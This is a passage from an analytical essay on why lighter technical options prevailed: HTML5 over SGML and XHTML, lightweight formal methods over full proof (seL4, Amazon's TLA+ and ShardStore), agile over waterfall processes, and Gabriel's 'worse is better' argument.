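The rules mostly describe what browsers were already doing. Where browsers disagreed, Hickson had to choose. He wanted a proper tree that scripts and page styles could both use and that did not depend on network conditions, and only Safari's method, of the four, produced one. In March 2011 Firefox shipped a parser that followed the new rules. Safari did so that July, and Opera and Internet Explorer followed in 2012. None of them had to wait for the others or for page authors to change their pages. Switching fixed a fifth of Opera's web compatibility bugs.

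By length, HTML5 is a heavier standard than SGML. Tuts+, a tutorial site, puts HTML5 at about 900 pages and SGML at 155. The comparison isn't quite fair, because HTML5 also defines all of HTML's elements and much of what scripts can do with them, while SGML leaves the choice of elements to its users. HTML5 is also more precise about errors. SGML defined correct documents in great detail and expected validators to recognise mistakes, but expressly left open what a system should do after finding one. Most Web pages contained mistakes, so browser makers most needed to know how to handle them.

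HTML5 could be so long because only the few companies that write browsers, and makers of similar tools, have to implement the parsing rules. People who write web pages can ignore them. Harold objected that the rules in effect made every stream of bytes a legal HTML document, and made parsers much harder to write. Baron (2007) thought the complexity already existed and was growing, because browser makers kept copying each other's behavior without understanding it. In Baron's view, exact rules and shared tests would at least stop it from growing.

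The history of HTML fits both sides of the argument between Megginson and Prescod. HTML spread while its real rules were informal and incomplete, but once enough pages depended on those rules, someone had to write them down formally.

### Where the standards ended up

Browser makers adopted HTML5's parsing rules in full, though no government required it. SGML itself never came into use on the Web. Elsewhere it is used only in a niche of technical publishing, much of which has moved to XML. ISO confirmed SGML as a current standard in September 2020, according to the catalogue entry for ISO (1986), but a standard can stay in the catalogue with very few users.

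XHTML 2 was displaced before its designers finished it. Strict XHTML survives in niche uses, notably e-books, where publishing software writes most of the files and can check them before release.

XML is the clearest example of a heavyweight standard that people adopted in a lighter form. Podcast and news feeds, map files and many office documents use it. It also became a common format for exchanging data between programs, although the simpler JSON has since replaced it in many web services. The stop-on-error rule has lasted much better in these uses than on web pages, probably because software writes most of the data and a wrong guess about a payment does more harm than a crooked heading. But people reading news feeds wanted the articles even if the file had a mistake, and by early 2004 developers were arguing over whether feed-reading programs should accept malformed XML.

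## Why did formal specification and proof stay rare in software?

Most programmers have never proved anything about their code, even though a team can benefit from proving its own program correct whether or not anybody else does the same. OSI, by contrast, gave an organisation little benefit until others had adopted it. The main reason proof stayed rare seems to be that a proof usually takes several times as much work as the program, and whoever pays for it gets only part of the benefit. Methods that use a formal specification without a full proof have done better, most visibly at Amazon.

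### A proof of a very small program

This program returns the larger of two numbers:

```
larger(a, b):
    if a >= b then return a
    otherwise return b
```

In a formal specification, the programmer states what must be true of the result, m, without saying how to compute it:

- m ≥ a and m ≥ b
- m = a or m = b

The second line is easy to forget. Without it, a program could always return the largest number the computer can store and still meet the specification.

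The proof has two cases. If a ≥ b, the program returns a, so m = a. Then m ≥ a, m ≥ b, and m is one of the inputs. Otherwise b > a, the program returns b, and the same reasoning works with a and b swapped. These two cases cover every pair of inputs. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs of 64-bit whole numbers, too many for anyone to test.

The proof assumes that either a ≥ b or b > a. This is always true of whole numbers, so the proof is valid for them, but it can fail for the floating-point numbers that most programming languages use for fractions. Those include a special value called "not a number", and every ordering comparison with it is false. If a has that value, the program returns b, and m ≥ a is false.

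Loops take more work to verify. *Applying Formal Methods Tools to an Electronic Warfare Codebase* (Li, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the defence company BAE Systems tried a verification tool on a five-line loop that adds up the numbers from 0 to 9. They had to add seven lines of annotation just to prove that the total was greater than zero. Some of these were loop invariants, statements that stay true each time round the loop. The engineers also had to help the tool establish that the loop would end, which they thought any novice could see.

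Larger systems need a richer language for specifications. Researchers at IBM's Vienna laboratory developed VDM in the 1970s, and researchers at Oxford developed Z a few years later. In both, a designer describes the system's data with sets and similar mathematical objects, then says what must be true before and after each operation. When a library lends a book, for example, the book must be on the shelf beforehand, and afterwards the borrower must have it and nothing else may have changed. Leslie Lamport's TLA+, from the 1990s, describes a system by the sequences of states it may pass through, which suits programs running on many computers at once.

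In the 1970s, advocates of proof had reason to think that industry would need it. Tony Hoare, who devised one of the main logics for proving programs correct, recalls in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* (1996) that it was then reasonable to expect unreliable components to severely limit the size and ambition of software. There were dire warnings about computers in aircraft, hospitals, weapons and nuclear power stations.

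### Who would read the proofs?

The best-known attack on program proof, *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), argued that proofs of programs would never play the part in computing that proofs play in mathematics. Their 1977 conference version, which has the same title, gives the reasoning most fully. Mathematicians, they said, believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, refereed it, argued about it over dinner, found other ways to prove it and used it in their own work, and rarely because somebody has derived it step by step from axioms.

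A single careful reader is a poor substitute for all this. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour conjecture in 1879, and no one found the flaw for eleven years. In a later case, American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's work. A third group eventually sided with the Americans.

DeMillo and colleagues argued in 1979 that proofs of programs would get little attention from other people, because the proofs are long and dull and the theorems interest no one else. "Nobody is going to run into a friend's office with a program verification", they wrote in a passage reproduced in *Nice counterpoint to De Millo, Lipton* (2009). They also described a fast text-searching algorithm that one of its inventors had proved correct and installed in a text editor at Berkeley. A systems programmer who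 didn't understand it replaced it with a much slower one.

Their second objection was about specifications. The French national railway had more than 3,000 pay rates for each employee, depending on things like how long the train had spent going uphill. Somebody has to turn rules like these into mathematics, and no proof can show that the mathematics matches what people wanted, because what they wanted was never formal.

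Some readers were delighted by the article. Allan Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, was grateful for its explanation of why he need not look for proofs of his programs. In Pomerantz (1979), *Letter to the Editor*, he called it the first article he had enjoyed in the journal since joining its publisher, the Association for Computing Machinery, in 1973. Lamport also wrote to the journal. Looking back on that reply in *Letter to the Editor*, he credits the article with some excellent observations but objects that it offered a false choice between sensible engineering with no verification and a version of verification that only naive people believed in, though he concedes there were quite a few of them. The article remains contentious. Lipton (2019), in *A Polemical Overreach*, reports that a colleague of the Harvard computer scientist Harry Lewis wanted it left out of a collection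 of classics.

DeMillo and colleagues anticipated the objection that a machine could check the proof. They imagined a programmer leaving a 300-line program with an automatic prover and coming back to the word "VERIFIED" and a 20,000-line proof. They didn't think partial help from a machine would be any better, because other people still wouldn't check the human's work for mistakes.

This part of their case is much weaker now. A modern proof assistant rejects a proof with a faulty step, so nobody needs to read the 20,000 lines. People still have to trust the checker, but many projects rely on the same one, so it gets much of the social testing that the article said program proofs would lack. The objection about specifications has held up much better, since a proof assistant can't check whether a specification describes what users need.

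### Hoare's mosquitoes

By 1996 the predicted crisis had not arrived, even though engineers had used formal proof on very little of the software in use. According to Hoare, telephone exchanges were running on tens of millions of lines of code that engineers updated thousands of times a year. Professionally written programs still reached customers with between one and ten errors per thousand lines. An analysis by Donald MacKenzie reliably attributed several thousand deaths to dependence on computers, but only ten or so of them came from software errors, mostly wrong radiation doses in cancer treatment.

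Hoare gave most of the credit to ordinary engineering. Companies had learned to manage software projects, especially by having experienced colleagues review the specification, design and code before work moved to the next stage. Good teams treated a failed test as evidence of a fault in how they worked, and fixed that as well as the program. Programmers also over-engineered their systems. They made each component check the messages it received, avoided clever memory-saving tricks, and wrote "audits" that searched the system's data for suspicious entries and reset them. In one kind of system, audits had lengthened the average time between crashes from hours to months. In 1977, DeMillo and colleagues had similarly urged programmers to reuse designs known to work and aim for tolerable failure rates, as bridge builders do.

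The success of debugging was harder to explain. Hoare compared debugging to killing the mosquitoes that bite you instead of draining the swamp where they breed, which is a hopeless way to control insects but works on programs. He explained the difference by distinguishing two kinds of bug. One kind causes failures right away, so programmers find and fix it. The other is far more numerous but rarely causes failures, because people use even general-purpose programs in very stereotyped ways and most paths through the code go unused.

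Hoare backed this up with a rough calculation. Suppose a typical remaining error in a mature system shows up only once in 5,000 years, and users discover 100 new errors each year. The system must then contain about 100 × 5,000 = 500,000 such errors. Correcting each one as it appeared would remove 100,000 in a thousand years, or only 20 per cent, even if no correction introduced a new error. He concluded that past a certain point both the customer and the supplier are better off leaving these errors alone.

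Hoare offered the two populations of bugs as a conjecture and wanted researchers to test it against real error records. The conjecture also depends on users behaving predictably. An attacker looks for paths that nobody normally takes, so a bug that does little harm in ordinary use can become dangerous once someone profits from finding it.

The figure of ten deaths depends heavily on what one counts. *Software is Infrastructure* (Bernardi, Francalanza and colleagues, 2025) lists problems with London's ambulance system in 1992, which led to an estimated 20 to 30 casualties, and a 2021 fault in routing software at the telephone company Orange, which cut off French emergency numbers for seven hours and indirectly caused five deaths. The London failure predates Hoare's paper, so he and MacKenzie were evidently using a narrower definition. *Software is Infrastructure* also cites an estimate that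 software failures cost the United States 1.56 trillion dollars in 2022. That is a strong reason to want better software, but proof would not have prevented many of those failures.

Hoare didn't think the research on proof had been wasted. Programmers had almost universally given up the "goto", a command that jumps to another part of the program, after theorists showed that any program could be written without it. IBM's senior managers needed that theorem before they would make the change company policy. Type checking, in which the compiler rejects a program that tries to add a number to a name, for example, also came from this research. Each check amounts to a small proof that the machine does for the programmer. In this lighter form, some of the ideas behind formal proof reached nearly everyone who writes code.

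### What a full proof costs

The best data on how much work a full proof takes come from seL4, a microkernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with complete control over the hardware, and a microkernel is one kept as small as possible. In 2009, a research group in Australia finished proving that seL4's C code meets its specification. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C and the proof at 200,000 lines. The proof did not cover 1,200 lines of startup code or 600 lines of assembly language.

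The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with a little over two for designing and writing the kernel. Assuming a person-year costs 200,000 dollars, a reasonable figure for skilled engineers, the proof cost 4 million dollars. At Hoare's rates, 8,700 lines of delivered code would contain between 8.7 and 87 errors. The proof pays for itself only if the average error would have cost somebody at least 46,000 dollars at the higher error rate, or 460,000 dollars at the lower one.

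Nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could use again, and the team thought it could verify a similar new kernel in six. The break-even point falls accordingly:

| Work counted | Person-years | Cost | Break-even cost per error, at 10 errors per 1,000 lines | Break-even cost per error, at 1 error per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof, with new tools | 20 | $4.0 million | $46,000 | $460,000 |
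| Work specific to seL4 | 11 | $2.2 million | $25,000 | $253,000 |
| Team's estimate for a similar kernel | 6 | $1.2 million | $14,000 | $138,000 |

These are averages over all errors, including Hoare's gentle ones, which cost almost nothing. If only one in ten of 87 errors did any harm, each harmful one would have to cost about $460,000 to justify the original proof. That is easy to believe for a kernel in a medical device or a military helicopter, but much less plausible for a program that draws charts.

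The calculation also leaves out maintenance. When the seL4 team added a feature that changed less than 5 per cent of the code but affected many other parts, repairing the proof took about a person-year. For a small, self-contained feature, the repair took less than a week. Most commercial software changes constantly, and its developers can't limit themselves to self-contained features.

On the other side, the C verification found 144 bugs in addition to the 16 that testing and student projects had already turned up. The kernel was still in development, so ordinary testing would have caught some of these later. Proof also compares well with the alternative for buyers who insist on high assurance. Trustworthy Systems puts conventional security certification at about 1,000 dollars a line, or 8.7 million dollars for seL4, and says it would give less assurance. (The team's 2009 paper used a figure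 ten times higher, so this comparison is rough.)

Whether a supplier proves its software correct depends on who would otherwise pay for the errors. The supplier pays for the proof, while customers and members of the public who never chose the product bear most of the cost of a crash or a stolen file. Hoare thought the supplier's main loss was the time of its best programmers, who estimated that they spent nearly half of it correcting errors. If each of seL4's 87 errors were to cost users 300,000 dollars and the supplier 10,000, users would lose 26 million dollars without the proof, but the supplier would save only 870,000 dollars by spending 4 million on it. Hoare noted that in every industry, error rates had dropped dramatically once the people who made the errors had to pay for them.

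### The lighter methods that spread at Amazon

Amazon runs its cloud services itself, so it bears the consequences when it loses a customer's data. Its engineers began using TLA+ in 2011. They write a model of a design, usually a few hundred lines long, and state what must always be true of it, for instance that the system never loses data it has agreed to store. A program called a model checker then tries every sequence of events the model allows, including crashes and lost messages, in a small version of the system. If a sequence breaks a rule, the checker shows it to the engineer step by step.

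*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes bugs that model checking caught. Tim Rath had designed the part of the DynamoDB database that copies data between data centres, tested it extensively and written informal proofs. He then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed model in a couple of weeks. The model checker found a bug that could lose data and took at least 35 steps to trigger. Another engineer, Bogdan Munteanu, modelled an algorithm with a known bug that had taken months of testing to find. The model checker found it in seconds, then showed that the team's planned fix didn't work.

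Formal methods had such a bad reputation that their advocates at Amazon at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof". They called their introductory talk "Debugging Designs" and described TLA+ as "exhaustively testable pseudo-code". By 2015, seven teams had used TLA+ on ten large systems. Newcombe and colleagues told engineers who asked that they could not know whether the finished code matched the model.

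The article says that engineers at all levels got useful results within two or three weeks, but enthusiasts wrote it, and many of the first users had volunteered. Brooker and Desai report in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* that as use spread beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled with TLA+ because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Amazon therefore turned to P, an existing language that it has developed further since 2019. In P, engineers describe a system as a set of communicating components, much as they already think of it. In 2023 Amazon added a tool that compares the records of a running system with the P model, which partly answers the question about finished code.

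Engineers directly checked the code of ShardStore, the software that stores customers' data on disk in Amazon's S3 service. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node in Amazon S3* (Bornholt, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) describes how they wrote a "reference model" for each component, a very simple program that behaves as the component should. For example, ShardStore tracks data with an elaborate structure spread across memory and disk, while the reference model for that structure is a plain lookup table that would be far too slow or fragile for real use. The test program sends the same random series of commands to both and reports any difference. Other checks simulate crashes and try different timings for tasks that run simultaneously.

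The ShardStore models came to 450 lines, about 1 per cent of the size of the code they described, and the checks prevented 16 bugs from reaching customers. Two experts worked on this for nine months and a third for three, a total of 1.75 person-years. At the rate assumed for seL4, that work would have cost 350,000 dollars, or about 22,000 dollars a bug. The seL4 proof cost surprisingly close to that, at about 28,000 dollars for each bug found during the C verification. But it cost far more per line of code, at 460 dollars compared with 8 for ShardStore.

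Amazon gave up certainty. Amazon Science's *AWS team wins best-paper award for work on automated reasoning* claims "nearly all of the benefits" of traditional proof, but Bornholt and colleagues are more careful and say that a clean result means only that the checks found no bug. They know of one bug that the checks missed, which a colleague found by reading the code. The tests had used such a large cache (a store of recently used data) that they rarely reached the code that runs when data is missing from it.

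The checks also stayed in use after the experts left. The team first wrote its models in specialised languages, but switched to Rust, the language of ShardStore, after considering who would maintain them. Engineers could then use the models in place of real components in their everyday tests, so they had a reason to keep the models up to date. By the time of the paper, engineers with no background in formal methods had last edited 18 per cent of the model and test code. *Using Lightweight Formal Methods to Validate a Key-Value Storage Node* (2021), a talk on the project, adds that a third of the engineers had written models or checks of their own.

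Amazon still does full proofs where a single error could be disastrous, such as in the code that decides who may access what.

### What practitioners say is in the way

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who use formal proof on software and analysed 29 of the interviews. Most worked in universities and more than half had helped to build the tools they used, so any bias in their answers should be towards optimism. Even so, one called verification "ridiculously expensive". Nineteen said the work takes a lot of expertise, 13 complained of immature tools, and 12 raised the problem of keeping proofs up to date as code changes. Twenty-two said that whether verification is worthwhile depends on how critical the software is.

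An earlier survey of experts, which Li and colleagues cite, put more emphasis on training. The main barriers it identified were that engineers don't learn formal methods, that academics build the tools and nobody maintains them professionally, and that the methods don't fit how companies develop software. The BAE team ran into much of this. Its engineers had little interest in any tool that required a new specification language, which ruled out proof assistants from the start. The tools that needed no annotations produced more than 160,000 warnings in total, about a quarter of them in library code.

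Better training would help, but companies teach difficult skills when they expect to profit from them, so the poor return is probably part of the reason experts are scarce. Several of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees hope that AI will improve the return by writing the proofs. Someone would still have to say what the software is for, which one interviewee described as the real bottleneck. The BAE engineers had no written requirements for individual functions, so somebody would have had to decide what a function was supposed to do before they could prove it correct.

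## Did agile methods displace heavyweight software processes because they worked better?

Agile methods displaced heavyweight processes only partly because they worked better. They split projects into short cycles and reduced paperwork. There is reasonable evidence that short cycles help, and engineers used them long before anyone called them agile. The evidence that less paperwork helps is much thinner, and large companies and makers of dangerous products have kept or restored much of the paperwork.

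### What a heavyweight process required

A government that pays a contractor to write software can't easily see how the work is going. In 1988 the US Department of Defense addressed this with the standard *Defense System Software Development*, usually called DOD-STD-2167A. It divided a project into eight activities: two of requirements analysis, two of design, one of coding and three of testing. It listed 18 kinds of document and included six formal reviews and two audits.

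Suppose the navy wants a radar display to show a new contact within one second. The contractor writes this into a requirements specification, which the navy must accept. Designers assign the requirement to a component, then to a unit within that component, and record both decisions. Programmers write and test the unit and keep a file of the results. Finally, people who did not write the software run a formal test under a plan that the navy has approved. The documents must trace the requirement through every step. If the navy sees the display and decides it needs contacts to appear within half a second, the contractor must prepare an engineering change proposal and revise the specification, design and test documents as well as the code.

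The standard required even capitalization to follow the government's style manual. Mark Atwood, who had to use the standard at work, typed out all of it, hoping to remember it.

The standard was flexible on paper. Agencies were supposed to delete requirements that didn't apply, activities could overlap or repeat, and contractors could choose their own development methods. But its milestones were still documents, and in *Iterative and Incremental Development* (2003), Larman and Basili think people were justified in reading the standard as a preference for "waterfall" development, in which a project goes through each stage once, in order.

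### What Royce recommended

Developing software in stages began as a remedy for writing code first and planning later. Code written that way had proved expensive to fix because nobody had prepared for testing or changes. Boehm, who proposed a "spiral" model as an alternative to development in stages, traces the staged approach to 1956 and the lessons of SAGE, a huge American air-defence system.

People usually blame the waterfall on Winston Royce's 1970 paper, *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems*. Royce, who had worked on spacecraft software, drew the sequence from requirements to operations and said that it "invites failure". Because testing comes at the end, developers don't discover until then that the program is too slow or needs too much memory, and the redesign could double the cost or the schedule.

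Opponents of the waterfall like to quote that passage. But Royce also called the approach "fundamentally sound" and proposed five additions to repair it, most of which made it heavier. He wanted designers to produce a preliminary design before the detailed analysis, and he wanted projects to document everything, build a trial version, plan the testing carefully and get the customer's formal commitment at several points. Royce thought 30 pages could specify five million dollars' worth of hardware, but that five million dollars' worth of software needed more than a thousand. If a project's documentation was in serious trouble, he advised replacing the managers and stopping all other work until it was fixed. *Who’s Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?* argues that the two popular descriptions of Royce, as the waterfall's inventor and as its first critic, are both wrong.

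Royce came closest to agile when he proposed building a trial version first. In a 30-month project, the team might spend 10 months on a pilot, then deliver a second version to the customer. Larman and Basili report that most later descriptions left this out. They also report that the main creator of DOD-STD-2167, the predecessor of 2167A, came to regret the standard. The literature and the people he consulted had recommended a single pass, and he hadn't heard of iterative development.

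### Short cycles before agile

The alternative was iterative development, in which a team builds a small working version and keeps extending it. Military and space contractors were already doing this in the 1970s. IBM spent about 200 person-years on a helicopter weapon system for the US Navy and delivered it in 45 monthly iterations. The requirements for the space shuttle's main flight software kept changing, so IBM built it in 17 iterations over 31 months. Other projects of the time, including the control system for the first Trident submarine, combined iterations with a long specification written at the start.

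Larman and Basili favour iteration and mostly chose successful projects, so we can't judge from their history how often it worked. It does show that short cycles were possible on large, dangerous, heavily documented systems. In 1987 and again in 1994, an advisory board told the Defense Department to abandon specify-then-build. In December 1994 the department replaced 2167A with a standard that described building software in increments. The US military had given up the waterfall, at least officially, six years before the Agile Manifesto.

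### The Manifesto and Scrum

In February 2001, seventeen advocates of lighter methods met at a ski resort in Utah. Jim Highsmith, who attended, recalls in the Agile Alliance's *History* that people had been calling these methods "light", but nobody much liked the word. Alistair Cockburn, for example, didn't want to be called a lightweight. The group settled on "agile" instead.

In *Manifesto for Agile Software Development*, Beck, Beedle and colleagues (2001) valued people and how they work together over processes and tools, working software over thorough documentation, cooperating with the customer over negotiating contracts, and adapting to change over sticking to a plan. They added that the second item in each pair has value too.

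A team can't run a project on four preferences, so it also needs a method. The most popular is Scrum, which two of the signatories had developed in the 1990s. Scrum Guides' *The Scrum Guide* (2020) describes a team of typically ten or fewer people who work like this:

1. One person, the product owner, keeps an ordered list of what the product needs, called the product backlog.
2. At the start of each "sprint", a fixed period of a month or less, the team agrees on a goal and chooses items from the list.
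3. The developers meet for 15 minutes every day to check progress and adjust the plan.
4. An item counts as finished only when it meets a written "definition of done", which might require tests and a review by a colleague.
5. At the end, the team shows the result to customers and other interested people, and together they decide what to do next.
6. The team discusses how the sprint went and what to change in the way it works.

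Under Scrum, the navy could see a working radar display within about a month, and its half-second requirement would become another item on the list. Scrum allows up to 20 hours of these meetings in a one-month sprint with 20 working days, about an eighth of each developer's time. But one team can start using Scrum next week, whatever the rest of the organisation does.

According to the Scrum Guide, anyone who leaves out parts of the framework is not doing Scrum. In practice, companies combine parts of different methods. *What Makes Agile Software Development Agile*, which draws on 556 responses to an international survey, describes how the methods become hybrids over time.

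### Do agile projects do better?

The most widely quoted figures come from the Standish Group, an American research and advisory firm. Its *CHAOS Report 2015* compares more than 10,000 projects and counts a project as successful if it finished on time and on budget with a satisfactory result.

| Project size | Agile projects that succeeded | Waterfall projects that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 58% | 44% |
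| Medium | 27% | 7% |
| Large | 18% | 3% |
| All | 39% | 11% |

The bottom row exaggerates the difference, because the waterfall projects were larger and large projects do worse with either method. The report doesn't give the mix of sizes, but we can estimate it from the success and failure rates, since each overall rate is a weighted average of the three above it. About a third of the waterfall projects must have been large, compared with around 7 per cent of the agile ones. If the agile projects had had the same mix of sizes as the waterfall ones, about 28 per cent of them would have succeeded. That reduces agile's lead from 28 percentage points to about 17.

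A lead of 17 points is still large, but outsiders cannot check it because Standish has not published its project records. *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures* (2010) criticises Standish's older definition of success, which required a project to be on time, on budget and complete. That definition tests only whether a project did worse than estimated, so a manager who doubles every estimate looks successful. The paper also applies Standish's definitions to 1,211 projects, and the results bear little relation to how those projects went. Jorgensen and Molokken-Ostvold (2006), in *How large are software cost overruns?*, compared another famous Standish figure, an average cost overrun of 189 per cent, with other surveys and concluded that it was probably much too high.

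For 2015 Standish replaced completeness with customer satisfaction in its definition of success. The change is sensible but suits agile teams, which commonly fix the deadline and let the features vary. The new definition can't explain agile's whole advantage, because Mountain Goat Software's *Agile Succeeds Three Times More Often Than Waterfall* reports a threefold advantage from Standish's 2011 report, which still required all the planned features.

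*Do Agile Methods Work for Large Software Projects?* (Jørgensen, 2018) offers a much smaller but better-documented comparison. It surveyed people at a 2015 seminar in Oslo about their most recent project, including how agile it had been, and got 101 usable answers. A project counted as acceptable if the respondent considered its benefits to the client, cost control and timekeeping all at least acceptable. Among projects costing less than a million euros, 72 per cent of the agile ones and 60 per cent of the non-agile ones were acceptable. Among larger projects, 13 of the 24 agile ones and none of the nine non-agile ones were acceptable.

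Nine projects is a small sample, but bad luck isn't the most likely explanation, because if the method made no difference, all nine would fail only about once in 230 tries. The bigger worry is that the teams not using agile practices may have been less competent or stuck with difficult contracts, since by 2015 most Norwegian teams at such a seminar used some. Jørgensen also warns that believers in agile tend to decide afterwards that a failed project wasn't properly agile. Since respondents supplied both ratings, that habit could produce part of the result.

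*Does Agile work?* (Serrador and Pinto, 2015) surveyed about 1,000 projects in several industries and also found that projects that were more agile did better. These studies all compare projects whose managers chose their own methods. Their results all favor agile, and I would bet that the advantage is real, but none of the studies separates the effect of short cycles from that of writing fewer documents.

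### Which projects suit which method?

Boehm and Richard Turner argued in *Balancing Agility and Discipline* (2003) that each approach has a "home ground", and they proposed five factors for choosing between them. Here are the factors for two invented projects, an app that lists concerts and the software for a hospital drug pump.

| Factor | Favours agile | Favours detailed planning | Concert app | Drug pump |
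|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A handful of people | Hundreds of people | 6 people | 80 people |
| Criticality | A defect causes inconvenience | A defect kills people | Someone misses a concert | A patient gets a fatal dose |
| Rate of change | Requirements change constantly | Requirements hardly change | 30% change each month | 2% change each month |
| Staff | Mostly experienced | A few experts can guide many beginners | Experienced | Mixed |
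| Culture | People like freedom | People like clear rules | Informal | Used to procedures |

The concert app suits agile on every factor. If its developers spent a month writing a full specification, about a third of it would be out of date by the time they finished. The pump mostly needs planning, but its menus may need to change several times as nurses try them. Boehm and Turner recommended mixing the approaches in such cases. The pump's team could fully specify the part that calculates doses, then develop the menus in short cycles.

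In Jørgensen's results, by contrast, agile had its biggest advantage on medium and large projects, possibly because requirements are more likely to change over a long project. But 15 of the 27 largest projects were only "partly agile", so many of those teams may have been following something like Boehm and Turner's advice.

### How the planning came back

Scrum gives little guidance on coordinating twenty teams working on one product. Large companies filled the gap with frameworks such as the Scaled Agile Framework (SAFe), which groups perhaps 50 to 125 people into an "agile release train". The people in each train plan together for about two days every two or three months, map which teams depend on each other, and then work in short cycles. Larger versions of SAFe add further layers of managers and planning. Scaled Agile Framework's *Agile Manifesto Principles* (2019) still reprints the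 principle that the best designs come from self-organising teams.

In VersionOne's *10th Annual State of Agile Report*, the share of respondents using SAFe rose from 19 per cent in 2014 to 27 per cent in 2015. VersionOne sold tools for agile projects, so its respondents were hardly typical, but the rise is believable. Some of the planning in SAFe is probably bureaucracy under a new name, but some is necessary because twenty teams can't all coordinate by talking face to face.

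Makers of medical devices kept their documents because the international standard for their software, IEC 62304, requires records of requirements, risks and tests. It doesn't prescribe a waterfall process, and in 2012 an American standards body published guidance on meeting such rules with agile methods. A team can include the records in its definition of done, so that a feature isn't finished until somebody has updated its risk analysis and linked each requirement to a test. Aircraft software also needs extensive records for certification, whatever the length of its development cycles.

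### Evidence, fashion or cheaper releases?

Comparative studies can't have persuaded the early adopters of agile methods, because hardly any such studies existed. In 2008, seven years after the Manifesto, a review that Jørgensen quotes still found that agile methods were "not necessarily" the best choice for large projects. But people did have experience of heavyweight projects going wrong, and that seems to have been enough to persuade the US military.

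Agile methods also spread partly because they were fashionable. Highsmith thought Extreme Programming, another agile method, had caught on mainly because it promised developers freedom from corporate absurdity. Later, statistics helped persuade managers. *Large Scale Agile and Scrum vs. Waterfall* (2015), an article on Scrum.org, turned Standish's success rates of 18 per cent for large agile projects and 3 per cent for large waterfall projects into the headline "6X More Successful". The arithmetic is correct, but 82 per cent of the large agile projects still fell short.

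The falling cost of releasing software probably mattered more than either. A company that sold programs on disks had to manufacture each new version, ship it and persuade customers to install it. A web company just updates its own servers. Suppose each month of development adds features worth $10,000 a month to users, and each release costs F dollars. Releasing every T months delays the average feature by T/2 months, so the monthly cost of delay and releases together is

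$$10{,}000 \times \frac{T}{2} + \frac{F}{T}$$

This is lowest when T = √(2F/10,000). If a release costs $500,000, the best interval is 10 months. If it costs $500, the best interval is about 10 days, and a specification meant to last a year makes much less sense.

Easier releases made short cycles worthwhile for ordinary companies, which could now learn from real users every few weeks. They can't explain the iterations on the shuttle, where engineers used short cycles internally to cope with changing requirements. The drug pump's makers may work in two-week sprints but release only once a year, because each release still requires retesting and perhaps a regulator's approval.

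## What explains why the lighter option wins?

The four losses so far probably don't share a cause. An explanation that works for a network protocol, which becomes more useful as more people adopt it, may not work for a method that one team can use alone.

### Worse is better

The best-known explanation comes from Richard Gabriel, whose company sold tools for Lisp, a programming language popular in AI research. By 1989 the Lisp business was going badly, while the C language and the Unix operating system were spreading widely. In *The Rise of Worse is Better*, Gabriel attributed this to a difference between two design philosophies.

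Designers who follow what Richard Gabriel called "the right thing", an approach he associated with MIT, want a system to be simple, correct, consistent and complete. They tolerate no incorrect behaviour, and if they have to choose, they make the system easy to use rather than easy to build. "Worse is better" designers, whom he associated with New Jersey and Unix, want the same four qualities but put ease of building first. They give up completeness whenever it would complicate the program, and they consider it "slightly better to be simple than correct".

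In Gabriel's example, a program asks the operating system to do something lengthy, such as reading a file, and an interruption arrives halfway through. In the MIT solution, the system backs out, returns the program to the point just before its request, and repeats the request later without the program having to handle the interruption. Unix keeps the operating system simple by reporting that the operation failed, so every programmer has to write code that checks for the failure and tries again.

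Unix and C gave people perhaps 50 to 80 per cent of what they wanted, but ran on small machines and were easy to move to new ones. Gabriel thought that such a system first spreads, then its users get used to less, and finally it improves until it is almost the right thing. By 1987 Lisp compilers were about as good as C compilers, but far more experts wanted to work on C. He also required the first version to be "basically right", and in his view C failed that condition as a language for AI.

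This mechanism can apply to anything that many people must build or adapt for their own machines. It matters much less when only a few companies have to build the thing, as with HTML5's parsing rules. Nobody has to port a method to a new computer, so the nearest equivalent to porting is the time a team needs to learn the method.

Gabriel soon attacked his own essay in *Worse is Better is Worse*, which he wrote under the pseudonym Nickieben Bourbaki. Posing as his own disappointed friend, he called the essay's advice "corrosive" and raised nine objections. He argued that the two philosophies had never really competed, because people bought the computer they could afford and Unix was the best system for it. Unix ran on the PDP-11, a cheap computer whose main alternative operating system was much worse. The systems that Lisp programmers admired ran on the PDP-10, which cost five times as much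 as even the PDP-11's successor. He also doubted that the MIT solution was more correct, since it took about a hundred pages of low-level code in which a small slip could cause a serious error.

Gabriel suggested in *Is Worse Really Better?*, published later in 1992 under his own name, that "right thing" designers might have been measuring quality wrongly. In 2000 he wrote a position paper against "worse is better" and, about a month later, another in favour. A later restatement, which Henney quotes in *Worse Is Better, for Better or for Worse*, is easier to defend. Under it, a design may cover only what is necessary, but whatever it covers must be correct. The Unix example would fail that test if a programmer forgot to check for the error.

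### Need and easy adoption

The IETF published Thaler and Aboba's study of successful protocols as RFC 5218. They wrote it for the Internet Architecture Board, which advises on the Internet's long-term technical direction. They count a protocol as successful if it meets its original goals and is widely deployed. They checked eight cases against the same list of factors, including real need, gradual adoption, free code and good technical design.

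Thaler and Aboba rate none of the six successes better than "fair" for design. The only design they rate as plainly good is TACACS+, a protocol for controlling who can log in to a network, and it lost to RADIUS, which had weaker security but offered an open specification and free code earlier. WEP, an early form of encryption for wireless networks, misused its cipher but still spread, because each network's owner could switch it on without asking anyone else and there was no alternative. Thaler and Aboba think weak security rarely slows a protocol's early spread, because attackers don't take much interest until many people use it.

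One of the eight cases, the Internet's basic protocol IPv4, fits their conclusion badly. They say that nobody could adopt IPv4 or its rivals gradually. IPv4 succeeded because there were still few enough computers for everyone to switch at once, and because its code was free.

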